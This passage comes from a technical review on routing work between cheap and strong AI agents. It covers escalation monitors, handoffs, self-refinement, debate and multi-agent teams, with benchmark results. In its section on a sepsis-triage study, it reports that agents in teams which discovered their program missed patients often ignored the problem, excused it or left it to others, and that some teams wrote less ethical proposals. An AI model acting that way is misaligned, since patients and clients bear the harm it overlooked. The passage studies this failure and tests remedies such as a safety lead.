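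The test measured speed on the developers' own hardware, not the price of using commercial models. AgentCollab switched models between consecutive steps about 45% of the time. With a commercial provider, losing cached text at each switch could cancel much of the saving.

### Monitors trained on past runs

Wei and colleagues monitor the agent with two small, separate classifiers. Each has 149 million parameters and reads the text of the agent's current step and up to five earlier ones. When the stuck monitor detects a stall, it passes the next step to a large model. The milestone monitor also reads the task description and flags points where the agent seems to have completed a meaningful part of the work. A large model then compares screenshots from before and after that part, and takes control if the result doesn't match the task. This second check is meant to catch drift without having the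 large model check every step.

To train the monitors, Wei and colleagues collected 300 runs and had GPT-5.2 label every step five times. They discarded steps that only one or two of the five labellings marked as positive. On new steps, the stuck monitor agreed with the labels 93.9% of the time. The milestone monitor found 65% of the milestones, and 59% of its alarms were correct. Leaving out the ambiguous steps probably made both results look better. These results also measure how well the monitors recognise a stall or milestone, which is easier than predicting whether the whole task will fail.

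The main test used OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real desktop computer. EvoCUA-8B alone solved 43.3% at 2.2 cents per task, and Kimi K2.5, a large open model, solved 60.1% at 13.2 cents. With the monitors, the pair solved 58.2% at 5.1 cents. A random mix of the two models at the same cost would have solved about 48%. Checking at regular intervals solved 55.1% at about 7 cents.

The choice of large model mattered even more. Pairing EvoCUA-8B with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 75% less than using Sonnet for every step, the largest saving in the study. But the pair cost 22.4 cents per task and solved 55.4% of tasks, while Kimi K2.5 alone cost less and solved more.

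### LEASH

A monitor can also check the cheap model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares these numbers with ones recorded during the same model's past successes and failures. The model already computes these numbers when it chooses an action, so checking them requires no extra model call. However, operators have to run the cheap model themselves, because commercial providers don't reveal hidden states.

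Claude Opus 5 is both the strong agent that takes over difficult tasks and the manager that splits every task into subgoals and checks the screen to see whether the agent has completed them. Even a task that never escalates therefore uses a strong model.

To build two reference banks, Wang and colleagues first ran the cheap agent on 99 tasks with the manager but without escalation. They stored the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the agent acted, and again at the end of every action. They labelled each prompt in the first bank by whether the task succeeded. They labelled each action in the second bank by whether the manager judged its subgoal complete, or by the outcome of the task if the manager reached no verdict.

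**The distance score.** LEASH rescales each number in a new hidden state by its average and spread in the bank, which gives a list z. Let μ_pass and μ_fail be the average lists for successes and failures, and let Σ describe how the numbers vary together within each group. The squared distance from either average is

d²(z, μ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

and the uncertainty score is

u = d²(z, μ_pass) − d²(z, μ_fail)

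A high score means the new state is closer to past failures than to past successes. Σ gives less weight to differences in directions where hidden states vary a lot anyway. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, u/2 plus a constant equals the log-odds that the cheap agent will fail.

Under that assumption, Wang and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the initial hidden state catches more failures at the same escalation rate. Catching the most failures does not guarantee the highest success rate, because the strong agent may also do poorly on those tasks, as Bouchard found with cascades.

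**The two gates.** One gate checks the score before the first action, and the other checks it after every action. An operator sets both thresholds by choosing the share of tasks to escalate at the start, p₀, and the total share, p. The second gate then has to escalate

(p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

of the remaining tasks. Wang and colleagues chose 25% at the start and 50% in total, so the second gate should escalate a third of the rest. They set its threshold so that a third of the remaining reference runs had at least one action above it, since a single high score triggers a handoff. The budget is only approximate. In the test, LEASH escalated between 43% and 64% of tasks, depending on the cheap model.

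The strong agent receives the instruction, the current screenshot, up to six of the cheap agent's latest steps, and a note that a weaker agent attempted the task and did not finish. The strong agent then keeps control until the task ends.

At every third step, the cheap model now reads what the strong agent has done and generates the action it would take itself. LEASH uses only the hidden state behind this action, and never carries the action out or shows it to the strong agent. If the score exceeds 90% of those in the reference runs, LEASH discards the strong agent's next action, prompts the agent to reassess its progress and has it choose again with more reasoning. LEASH can intervene up to six times per task, but stops once two interventions have changed the action. The method assumes that steps that appear difficult for the cheap model are usually difficult for the strong one too.

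Wang and colleagues tested LEASH on 262 OSWorld tasks with four cheap models:

| Cheap agent | Alone | Random escalation | LEASH | Cost per task with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.37% | 59.98% | 67.18% | $0.3627 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.40% | 61.72% | 73.66% | $0.4117 |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.04% | 55.41% | 66.03% | $0.3500 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.91% | 63.30% | 69.85% | $0.3622 |

Claude Opus 5 alone solved 72.90% of the tasks at $0.5094 per task. The best version of LEASH cost 19.2% less and solved two more tasks, but that difference of two is too small to show that it is better at solving them. LEASH also had the manager's help, which Opus alone did not.

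LEASH beat random escalation by 6.55 to 11.94 points when both escalated the same share of tasks, but their costs were not matched. With Qwen3.5, the lead falls from 11.94 to 9.1 points at equal cost. The random baseline also lacks LEASH's observer. Without it, LEASH solved 67.94% of tasks at $0.4050, only about 4 points more than random escalation would achieve at the same cost.

The number of solved tasks rose from 178 to 193 with the observer, which cost less than a cent per task, but much of this improvement is probably chance variation between runs. The observer intervened in only 31 tasks, which account for five of the 15 extra successes. The other ten came from tasks where it never intervened. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of the interventions.

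There is better evidence for monitoring the task as it runs. With the observer switched off, the initial gate alone achieved 59.9% success at $0.312, and the gate that checks every action achieved 71.7% at $0.417. Using both gates achieved 67.9%, so the decision at the start added no measurable benefit. Timing also mattered on the tasks that LEASH escalated most often. It solved 64.6% of them at $0.67 each, compared with 60.4% at $0.79 when the researchers shuffled the handoff times.

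Wang and colleagues also tried the stuck and milestone monitors with EvoCUA-8B and Opus 5. This combination solved 58.4% of tasks at $0.282, roughly what random escalation would achieve at that cost. The monitors did much better in their developers' own test, perhaps because the models and set-up were different.

### Why early warnings help in some studies

LEASH succeeds even though its signal during a task is also weak, so it contradicts *Last Step Matters* less than it seems to. The score after each action had an AUROC of 0.61 and 0.58 for the two models that Wang and colleagues report, much like stated confidence halfway through a research question. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one predicts the outcome of a subgoal and the other the final answer. Still, both studies suggest that it is hard to predict during a task whether an agent will eventually fail.

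The response to an alarm explains more of the difference. In LEASH, an alarm brings in a model that solves nearly twice as many tasks as Qwen3.5 alone, so even random escalation helps a great deal, and a weak signal can improve on that. In the study by Li and colleagues, an alarm during a run only made the same model reflect, which used up steps and might interrupt a change of direction the agent was about to make anyway.

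The type of task also matters. An agent can abandon a web search without consequences, but changes it makes to files or settings persist. Li and colleagues tested this idea on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out with typed commands, and found 2.1 changes of direction per run, compared with 8.5 on BrowseComp. Halfway through, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the model. OSWorld tasks also change the state of the computer, so early signals may work better there than in research tasks.

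A better signal can help even in research tasks. Li and colleagues had a second model look for repeated failed searches, and its AUROC halfway through BrowseComp runs was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. AgentCollab also improved results on BrowseComp-ZH, one of the three sets on which early confidence did badly. Its progress flag only has to detect that the last few steps achieved nothing, and a false alarm uses the large model for only a few steps.

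The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the type of task and the help that follows an alarm, and partly from the choice of signal. Neither study settles this, because Wang and colleagues did not test hidden states on research questions and Li and colleagues did not test escalation to a stronger model. As in other cascades, waiting until the end also means that the cheap agent may already have taken an action, such as sending a refund.

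### What passes at a handoff

When a stronger agent takes over, the system has to decide how much of the earlier work to give it. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 500 coding problems of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, or from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol, at seven points during the first half of a typical run. The table covers only problems on which a switch took place, and each cell gives the share solved and the average cost.

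| What the strong model receives | Claude | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No switch, cheap model only | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Edited files and full transcript | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Edited files and the cheap model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Nothing, restart from the original files | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |
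| No switch, strong model only | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |

Coding tools normally pass on the full transcript, but doing so gave the strong model less than half of its usual advantage. With the Claude models, it also cost more than discarding the work and starting again. The strong model has to process the long transcript at every step, so each step cost 2.2 times as much as with a summary. The lower success rate suggests that the strong model also followed some of the cheap model's mistakes. The edited files alone also seem to have hurt its performance, since it did better when it started from the original files.

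These results may understate how well escalation works in practice. Ganz and colleagues switched at fixed points whether or not the cheap model was doing badly, which meant many switches interrupted work that was going well. They also calculated the restart results from separate runs of each model instead of actually restarting.

The result was reversed when the strong model started and the cheap one finished: the cheap model did better with the full transcript than without it. With the Claude models, it solved 65.6% of tasks with the transcript and 60.9% with the edited files alone. It also took 1.6 times as many steps without any transcript as with a summary, and twice as many when the models were GPT-5.6. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) gives a name to this extra work, which includes rereading files, repeating tests and guessing what the previous agent intended.

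The value of the earlier work also depends on the task. On BrowseComp, the GPT-5.6 pair recovered 96% of the strong model's advantage after a handoff with the full transcript, so the cheap model's searches did little harm. But they saved the strong model only three of about 33 steps, and restarting would still have been cheaper. In conversations where the user reveals the requirements gradually, escalation recovered 86% of the advantage, because the strong model had taken over by the time the user gave the last requirement.

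A strong agent therefore needs the original request, the current state, and probably only a short account of what the cheap agent tried. It also needs a reliable record of any actions with lasting effects. For example, an agent that takes over the exchange-or-refund request needs to check whether a refund has already gone out, and the shop's payment records are a safer source than the cheap agent's summary.

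### One-way switching and repeated work

LEASH switches only once. One reason to do this is the cost of uncached text, and another is that the cheap agent might otherwise return to the kind of step it has just failed on. TACIT-Switch also switches only once, but learns the best moment to do so.

To train it, Lei and Huang ran a cheap and a strong model on the same tasks. When only the strong one succeeded, a third model read the failed run and marked a range of steps where failure was already clear but recovery still looked possible. During a new task, the system adds up warning signs such as repeated actions, invalid actions and a lack of change in the surroundings. It hands over when

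π × F(R)

exceeds a threshold. Here π is the estimated probability that the strong model would solve the task from the start, R is the running total of warning signs, and F(R) is the estimated probability that a task the strong model can solve has reached the point where it needs help.

Lei and Huang tested this on 274 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen models of 9 and 27 billion parameters. They measured cost by counting model calls and weighting them by model size:

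| Policy | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 48 | 99 |
| Strong model for single steps | 110 | 177 |
| Restart with the strong model if the first four actions look bad | 115 | 190 |
| Permanent handoff after 16 actions | 137 | 181 |
| TACIT-Switch | 159 | 183 |
| Strong model only | 163 | 208 |

The system solved 22 more tasks when the moment to escalate was chosen for each task than with a fixed handoff, at about the same cost. The exact step mattered less. Of 75 tasks that only the strong model had solved when working from the start, it solved 52 when it took over at the marked step, 56 when it took over three actions earlier and 47 when it took over three actions later. An operator who is unsure when to escalate should probably do it a little early.

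Single-step help performed poorly, but that policy also used a different signal, so the result does not clearly support one-way switching. AgentCollab returns control to the small model and still came close to the large model's performance. Ganz and colleagues' results also suggest that a cheap model can make good use of a strong model's work, so returning control may be worthwhile once the difficult part is over.

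As in a cascade, the operator still pays for the cheap agent's work after escalating, but here the operator also pays for any searches or tests that the strong agent repeats. Ganz and colleagues calculated that, in restarts, the abandoned work added 25% to the cost of using Claude Opus 4.7 alone and 9% to the cost of using GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

The strong agent also has to read the history it inherits, which a count of model calls leaves out. Lei and Huang weighted both calls and tokens by model size. TACIT-Switch used 4% fewer weighted calls than the restart policy in the table but 2.5% more weighted tokens, though it also solved 44 more tasks.

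## What difficult cases receive and how much it helps

A system can hand a difficult case to a stronger model, or give it more model calls, more agents or a human reviewer. Each option corrects some wrong answers and turns some right ones wrong, so accuracy improves only by the difference.

### The costlier procedures

In self-refinement, a model answers, criticises its own answer and revises it. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that revises at most twice and stops early if the criticism finds nothing to change, so it takes two to five calls. The method depends on how well the model diagnoses its own mistakes, because it will approve a wrong answer if it misses the mistake and replace a right answer with a wrong one if it finds fault too readily.

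Best-of-N generates N answers separately and uses one more call to select one, so three answers take four calls. It works only if the answers differ, at least one is right, and the selector picks a right one. A poor selector can discard a right answer even when two of the three candidates give it.

In a two-agent debate, the agents answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. A judge then writes the final answer from the two revisions, for a total of five model calls. The result depends on how well the agents criticise each other's answers and how well the judge resolves disagreements. An agent may abandon a right answer after reading a wrong one, and larger debates can lose information between rounds. Gao and colleagues describe a competition problem on which one of three solvers reached the correct answer, 55. A summariser then reported only that the solvers disagreed,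 and that solver switched to 28 in the next round.

Adding an independent verifier to a single call makes two calls, or three if the verifier rejects the answer and the system tries again. The verifier has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is easier if it has information the first model lacked, such as test results. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the verifier rejects 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, so more than half of the rejected answers were right. If a second attempt succeeds on 50% of the rejected cases that were wrong and 90% of those that were right, it corrects 35 errors and creates 9 new ones, reducing the total number of errors from 100 to 74.

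In a full team, a coordinating agent usually splits the case into parts, gives each part to an agent with its own loop and tools, and assembles the results. The number of calls has no fixed limit. In tests by Gao and colleagues, teams wrote 2 to 22 times as many output tokens as a single agent. A team depends on a sensible division of work and on accurate messages. Its agents can also overload one another. In one coding team, the analyst and the tester raised so many unnecessary special cases that the programmer failed a task.

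Human review needs at most one more model call, to write a summary for the reviewer. How much it helps depends on the reviewer's knowledge, attention and time, and on whether any summary includes the relevant details. A hurried reviewer may approve everything, or overrule a correct answer that looks odd. The main drawbacks are wages and delay, which can easily outweigh a few extra model calls in the escalation rule.

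### Five models and 600 problems

Leins and colleagues compared self-refinement, best-of-three and debate with single calls. They tested five open-weight models on 200 Codeforces programming problems, 200 Lichess chess puzzles and 200 high-school mathematics competition problems. Each problem had a difficulty rating based on how well people had done on it.

Researchers can easily bias such a comparison by polishing the prompts of the method they favour. For programming and chess, Leins and colleagues therefore used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts, tests them on practice problems and keeps the best version. Every method had the same maximum budget. A debate uses more tokens per trial than a single call, so on programming the budget allowed 448 trials for debate and 750 for the single call. GEPA did not improve the mathematics prompts, so the researchers wrote those by hand.

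| Procedure | Programming | Chess | Mathematics | Tokens relative to one optimised call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, plain prompt | 61.6% | 29.5% | 89.3% | 0.8–1.1 |
| One call, optimised prompt | 61.5% | 31.0% | 87.9% | 1 |
| Self-refinement | 66.1% | 30.7% | 89.8% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Best-of-three | 65.7% | 33.0% | 90.5% | 2.7–3.8 |
| Debate | 63.7% | 31.9% | 89.1% | 3.0–3.4 |

The scores are averages over the five models, and the token figures count each output token four times because output costs more. Self-refinement on programming had the largest gain over the optimised call, at 4.6 points. Self-refinement and best-of-three beat the optimised call on programming and mathematics by more than chance would explain. Debate showed no such gain in any domain, and no procedure showed one on chess.

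These figures also show how expensive an error must be for preventing it to save money. On programming, self-refinement uses an extra 1.12 calls' worth of tokens per problem and prevents 4.6 errors per hundred problems, or about 24 calls' worth per error prevented. Best-of-three uses about 66 calls' worth per error prevented, and debate about 109. If a call costs 5 cents and delay costs nothing, self-refinement saves money once an error costs more than about $1.20, so even a small reduction in errors can be worth paying for.

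The results vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. Each cell below gives the percentage-point changes from the optimised call for self-refinement, best-of-three and debate, in that order. One problem is worth half a point, so differences of two or three points mean little.

| Model | Programming | Chess | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +2.5 / −4.0 / −0.5 | −3.0 / −4.0 / −6.5 | +3.0 / +2.5 / +1.5 |
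| Gemma 4 | +5.0 / +3.0 / +4.5 | +3.5 / +12.0 / +6.0 | +7.0 / +6.5 / +11.0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | +11.5 / +18.0 / −1.5 | 0.0 / +0.5 / +0.5 | +1.0 / +2.5 / −9.5 |
| GPT-OSS Puzzle 88B | +3.5 / +2.0 / +6.0 | +1.0 / +6.0 / +7.5 | −0.5 / +1.0 / +2.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 | +0.5 / +2.0 / +2.5 | −3.0 / −4.5 / −3.0 | −1.0 / +0.5 / +0.5 |

Debate hurt GLM most in mathematics, where it corrected 5 wrong answers and turned 24 right answers wrong. With Gemma on the same problems, it corrected 23 and turned one wrong.

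Some of the largest gains are partly due to a weak baseline. GEPA optimised the prompts with DeepSeek, and the other four models used the same prompts. On programming, the optimised prompt lowered GLM's single-call score from 49.0% to 38.5%, so best-of-three gained 18 points over the optimised call but only 7.5 over a plain call. Gemma's 11-point gain from debate in mathematics also shrinks to 2 points when compared with a plain call. On chess, Gemma's optimised call reached its 120,000-token output limit on 97 of 200 puzzles, and best-of-three probably helped mainly because another attempt often finished.

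A stricter comparison uses whichever single prompt worked better for each model in each domain as the baseline. The best of the three procedures that use more compute beats this baseline in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and domain, by 0.5 to 9.5 points. It ties in one and loses in three, all on chess.

### What difficulty predicts

Problems that were hard for people were also hard for the models. On programming, a plain single call solved 92% of the easiest tenth of problems and 38% of the hardest tenth. But the benefit of extra calls did not rise steadily with difficulty in any domain. On programming, it peaked in the second-hardest quarter, where self-refinement gained 10.4 points and best-of-three gained 9.2. In the hardest quarter, they gained 2.0 and 1.6. On the hardest quarter of the chess puzzles, all three procedures did slightly worse than a single call.

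Simple arithmetic suggests why. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, three attempts and a perfect selector raise the chance of success by

1 − (1 − p)³ − p

A perfect selector adds the most, 38 points, when the model's chance of solving a case in one attempt is about 42%. It adds only 9 points when that chance is 5%, and 5 points when it is 95%. Real selectors add much less, but they are still most promising on cases that the model sometimes solves. In mathematics, the models still solved about half of the hardest tenth of problems, and the largest gain came in the hardest quarter.

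The pattern looks stronger than the statistical evidence for it. Leins and colleagues tested for a straight-line relationship between difficulty and benefit, which would miss a peak in benefit at medium difficulty. Their estimates are also consistent with a moderate trend in either direction.

The study also doesn't rule out routers that learn difficulty relative to a model. DAAO and ODAR learn at least partly from the failures of a model or workflow, which should predict a model's next failure better than a chess rating, which reflects what people find hard. But the escalation rule also needs the error rate of the procedure it escalates to, which depends on the model. A router trained on GLM would learn to use best-of-three for programming, but best-of-three made DeepSeek worse at programming.

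Better selection of which answers to refine could be valuable. Self-refinement corrected 43 of GLM's programming answers and spoiled 20, a net gain of 11.5 points. A router that sent only those 43 answers for refinement would gain 21.5 points. No router could achieve the full gain, because some of the corrections were probably luck.

### From one agent to a team

Gao and colleagues also measured how their cascade from a single agent to a team compares with using either alone. These results are for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

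| Problems | Single agent | Team | Cascade | Cascade's tokens as a share of the team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 12% |
| Short Python functions (HumanEval) | 90.2% | 93.3% | 94.5% | 34% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 79.6% | 80.8% | 84.4% | 39% |
| Data-science code (DS-1000) | 62.9% | 62.3% | 71.2% | 56% |
| Practical coding (BigCodeBench) | 47.4% | 46.0% | 54.9% | 81% |
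| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 25.0% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 80% |
| Hard practical coding (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 22.3% | 23.0% | 32.4% | 97% |

The cascade's seemingly excellent results rest on the generous assumption that checking an answer uses no tokens and never produces a mistake. In every row, the cascade's token count is what such a check would give, apart from small rounding differences: the single agent's tokens plus the team's tokens multiplied by the single agent's error rate. A thorough set of tests can come close to this for code, but checking a competition answer usually means solving the problem again.

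With a perfect check, the cascade solves every problem that either the single agent or the team solved, so the table also shows how often using the team made the result worse. On DS-1000, the team solved 8.3% of problems that the single agent got wrong, but failed on 8.9% that the single agent got right. On AIME, the team solved 13.3% more problems and failed on none that the single agent got right, but it used 20 times as many tokens.

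The single agent could also use the check. On DS-1000, one team run used as many tokens as five single-agent runs, so a fairer test would let the single agent retry several times before calling the team.

For work without a reliable check, Gao and colleagues had Gemini rate each request's difficulty and sent only the hard ones to the team. On a mixture of GSM8K and AIME problems, this was 2% more accurate than always using the team and cost half as much. But GSM8K's school exercises are fairly easy to tell apart from AIME's competition problems, and most workloads are less clearly divided.

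A company that keeps a team of agents can save money by upgrading only the agent that limits the result. Gao and colleagues have each agent state its confidence, then credit it for high confidence when the final answer is right and low confidence when it is wrong. The agent with the least credit receives a better model. In a test with three agents, this method picked the best one to upgrade and, in a second trial, the best one to downgrade, while random guessing would get both right one time in nine.

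### Equal budgets

A multi-agent system that uses many times more tokens than a single model may do better because of the extra tokens rather than the teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies to test this. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer from one model, the advantage disappeared when the single model answered several times. On average, multi-agent systems were 4.2 points less accurate than baselines that sampled several answers or had a matched budget.

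In earlier experiments, five agents debated their answers across 14 combinations of model and test. A single agent's answer was right 67.0% of the time, and the answer after the debate was right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate used extra tokens and lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

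Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a condition for when this happens. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round of debate, u the probability that the round turns a wrong agent right, and w the probability that it turns a right agent wrong. The round changes the expected share of right agents by

(1 − p)u − pw

which is negative when p is greater than u/(u + w). If u is 30% and w is 10%, debate helps while fewer than 75% of the agents are right and does harm above that. The formula assumes that u and w stay the same however many agents are right, which is unrealistic, but it gives a reason to keep routine cases out of a debate.

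Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. They used two sets of questions that require several linked facts, and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives average accuracy:

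| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Steps in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtasks in parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Specialised roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Several answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, the models barely reasoned, so that column is weak evidence about teamwork. The single agent led at 1,000 tokens, but three of the team designs almost caught up at 10,000. Debate beat the single agent in some settings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% on the harder question set, compared with 41.9% for the single agent and 45.5% for a single agent prompted to give a longer analysis. The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent generally used much less of its budget than the teams did.

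Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical explanation. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a single agent has, and M the messages that agents in a team write from that context. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y. A single agent that used its context perfectly could therefore always match a team that worked from messages.

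Real models do not use their context perfectly, so a team can gain by filtering out confusing material. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent still outperformed the team that worked in sequence, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. The argument for a single agent also assumes that the team has no extra information, which is not true when only a legal agent can access company policy.

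The two designs made different errors. Among 1,175 of the harder questions, tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 124 were answered correctly only by the single agent and 72 only by the sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent never reached. But on 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the right answer appeared in the team's working but not in its final answer.

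### When collaboration stops helping

All of these questions have short answers and need no tools. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in which agents search the web, analyse company finances, plan in a game, do office work, repair software or type commands into a terminal. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently. In the other three, they reported to a coordinator, exchanged messages directly, or did both. The researchers kept the tools, prompts and computing budgets the same, though Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the computing budgets as approximately matched.

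The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well the single agent already did. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025, preprint) found that extra agents tended to make results worse once the single agent solved more than about 45% of tasks. In the published version, Kim and colleagues report that a threshold of this kind correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of validation configurations on software repair and terminal tasks. A rule that always predicted failure would be right whenever teams failed to help, so the 94% needs to be compared with the share of configurations in which that happened.

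Results also depended heavily on the type of task. In the preprint, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than the single agent in financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. In game planning, where each step limits the next, independent agents did 70% worse than the single agent, and every other kind of team did at least 39% worse. These changes are relative, so a 70% fall would reduce a score of 50% to 15%. The preprint's statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations but explained only 37% of the variation in performance, so it is more useful for choosing a design than for forecasting a score.

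Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, and results from other kinds of work support that caution. Leins and colleagues found that extra calls helped on programming, where a single call already solved over 60% of problems, but gave no reliable gain on chess, where a single call solved about 30%. The threshold also describes a set of tasks as a whole, so a shop whose agent handles 90% of requests correctly may still need a more extensive procedure for the exchange-or-refund request.

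### Why more checkers can mean less checking

Teams may also overlook problems that a single agent would have dealt with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

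Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals and the agents had to decide which one to give up.

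With three of the five models, the teams' programs missed far more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The share they caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. The gap was 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, which involved a trade-off between popularity and misinformation in a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

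Srinivasan and colleagues explain much of the sepsis gap by diffusion of responsibility, a term from 1960s research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Each programmer had one module to write. The teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Agents that did discover this were more likely to ignore the problem, excuse it or leave it to another agent. Staying within an assigned job is often sensible, but here no agent's job covered the whole program.

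Averaged across models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to 4 points. However, another Claude model identified these behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which weakens this evidence. The evidence is also weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

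Adding more review did not reliably work. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

Adding a second checker can let more errors through if each relies on the other. In a hypothetical case, one careful checker misses 20% of errors, and two whose misses are independent together miss 4%. If relying on each other raises each checker's miss rate to 50%, together they miss 25%, which is more than the 20% a single careful checker would miss.

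It worked much better when the manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the whole program and let that agent change any file. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably help.

| Team | Change in sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| With a group chat | +13 points (could be chance) |
| With a safety document | +15 points |
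| With a safety lead | +26 points |
| With both a document and a lead | +32 points |

The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document did not make the agents test more, so it probably helped by making their decisions more cautious. The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy on both software tasks, though with Opus 4.6 they closed only part of the gap on the news task.

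All five models were versions of Claude, so other models may behave differently. The score also rewards caution, since a program that treated everybody would catch every case. The results therefore concern how teams resolve a conflict between goals, not how many ordinary mistakes they make. A similar remedy did help in a different task, writing consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical requests. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

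## Checks placed before consequential actions

An operator can also reserve high-assurance checks for actions where a mistake would matter. A mistaken lookup does almost no harm, so such a check is rarely worthwhile, but a mistaken refund may lose the whole sum. Routing by consequence therefore lets the agent read records and talk to the customer with little overhead, and adds a check when the agent proposes an action that changes something or is hard to undo.

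This kind of routing doesn't require estimating how difficult a case is. Developers know which tools change records, so ordinary software can hold those calls for checking and let the others through. This rule can miss harmful actions, such as a lookup that exposes private information or a message that promises a refund company policy forbids.

### A small model that needs permission to write

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, describe SpecAgent, a system in which a small model with 4 billion parameters talks to the customer and looks things up without supervision. When the small model proposes a change to a record, the software holds the action while a large model with 397 billion parameters reads the conversation and the small model's latest steps. The large model accepts a step if it is a valid move towards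 the goal, even if it would have chosen a different one. It keeps the steps before the first one it rejects, and can replace the rejected step with its own.

SpecAgent was tested on τ²-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks. A language model plays the customer, and software compares the final records with the correct ones.

| Tasks | Small model alone | SpecAgent | Large model alone |
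|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, tasks solved | 80.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Retail, average time | 46 seconds | 88 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Airline, tasks solved | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Airline, average time | 70 seconds | 126 seconds | 305 seconds |

SpecAgent called the large model about 3 times per conversation, compared with 13 or 14 times when the large model did everything. Two variations added more checks. In one, the large model also reviewed replies to the customer, and in the other it reviewed every group of steps, including lookups. Both made more than three times as many large-model calls as SpecAgent, took 2.5 to 3 times as long, and solved fewer tasks, perhaps partly because each extra review is another chance to reject a valid step.

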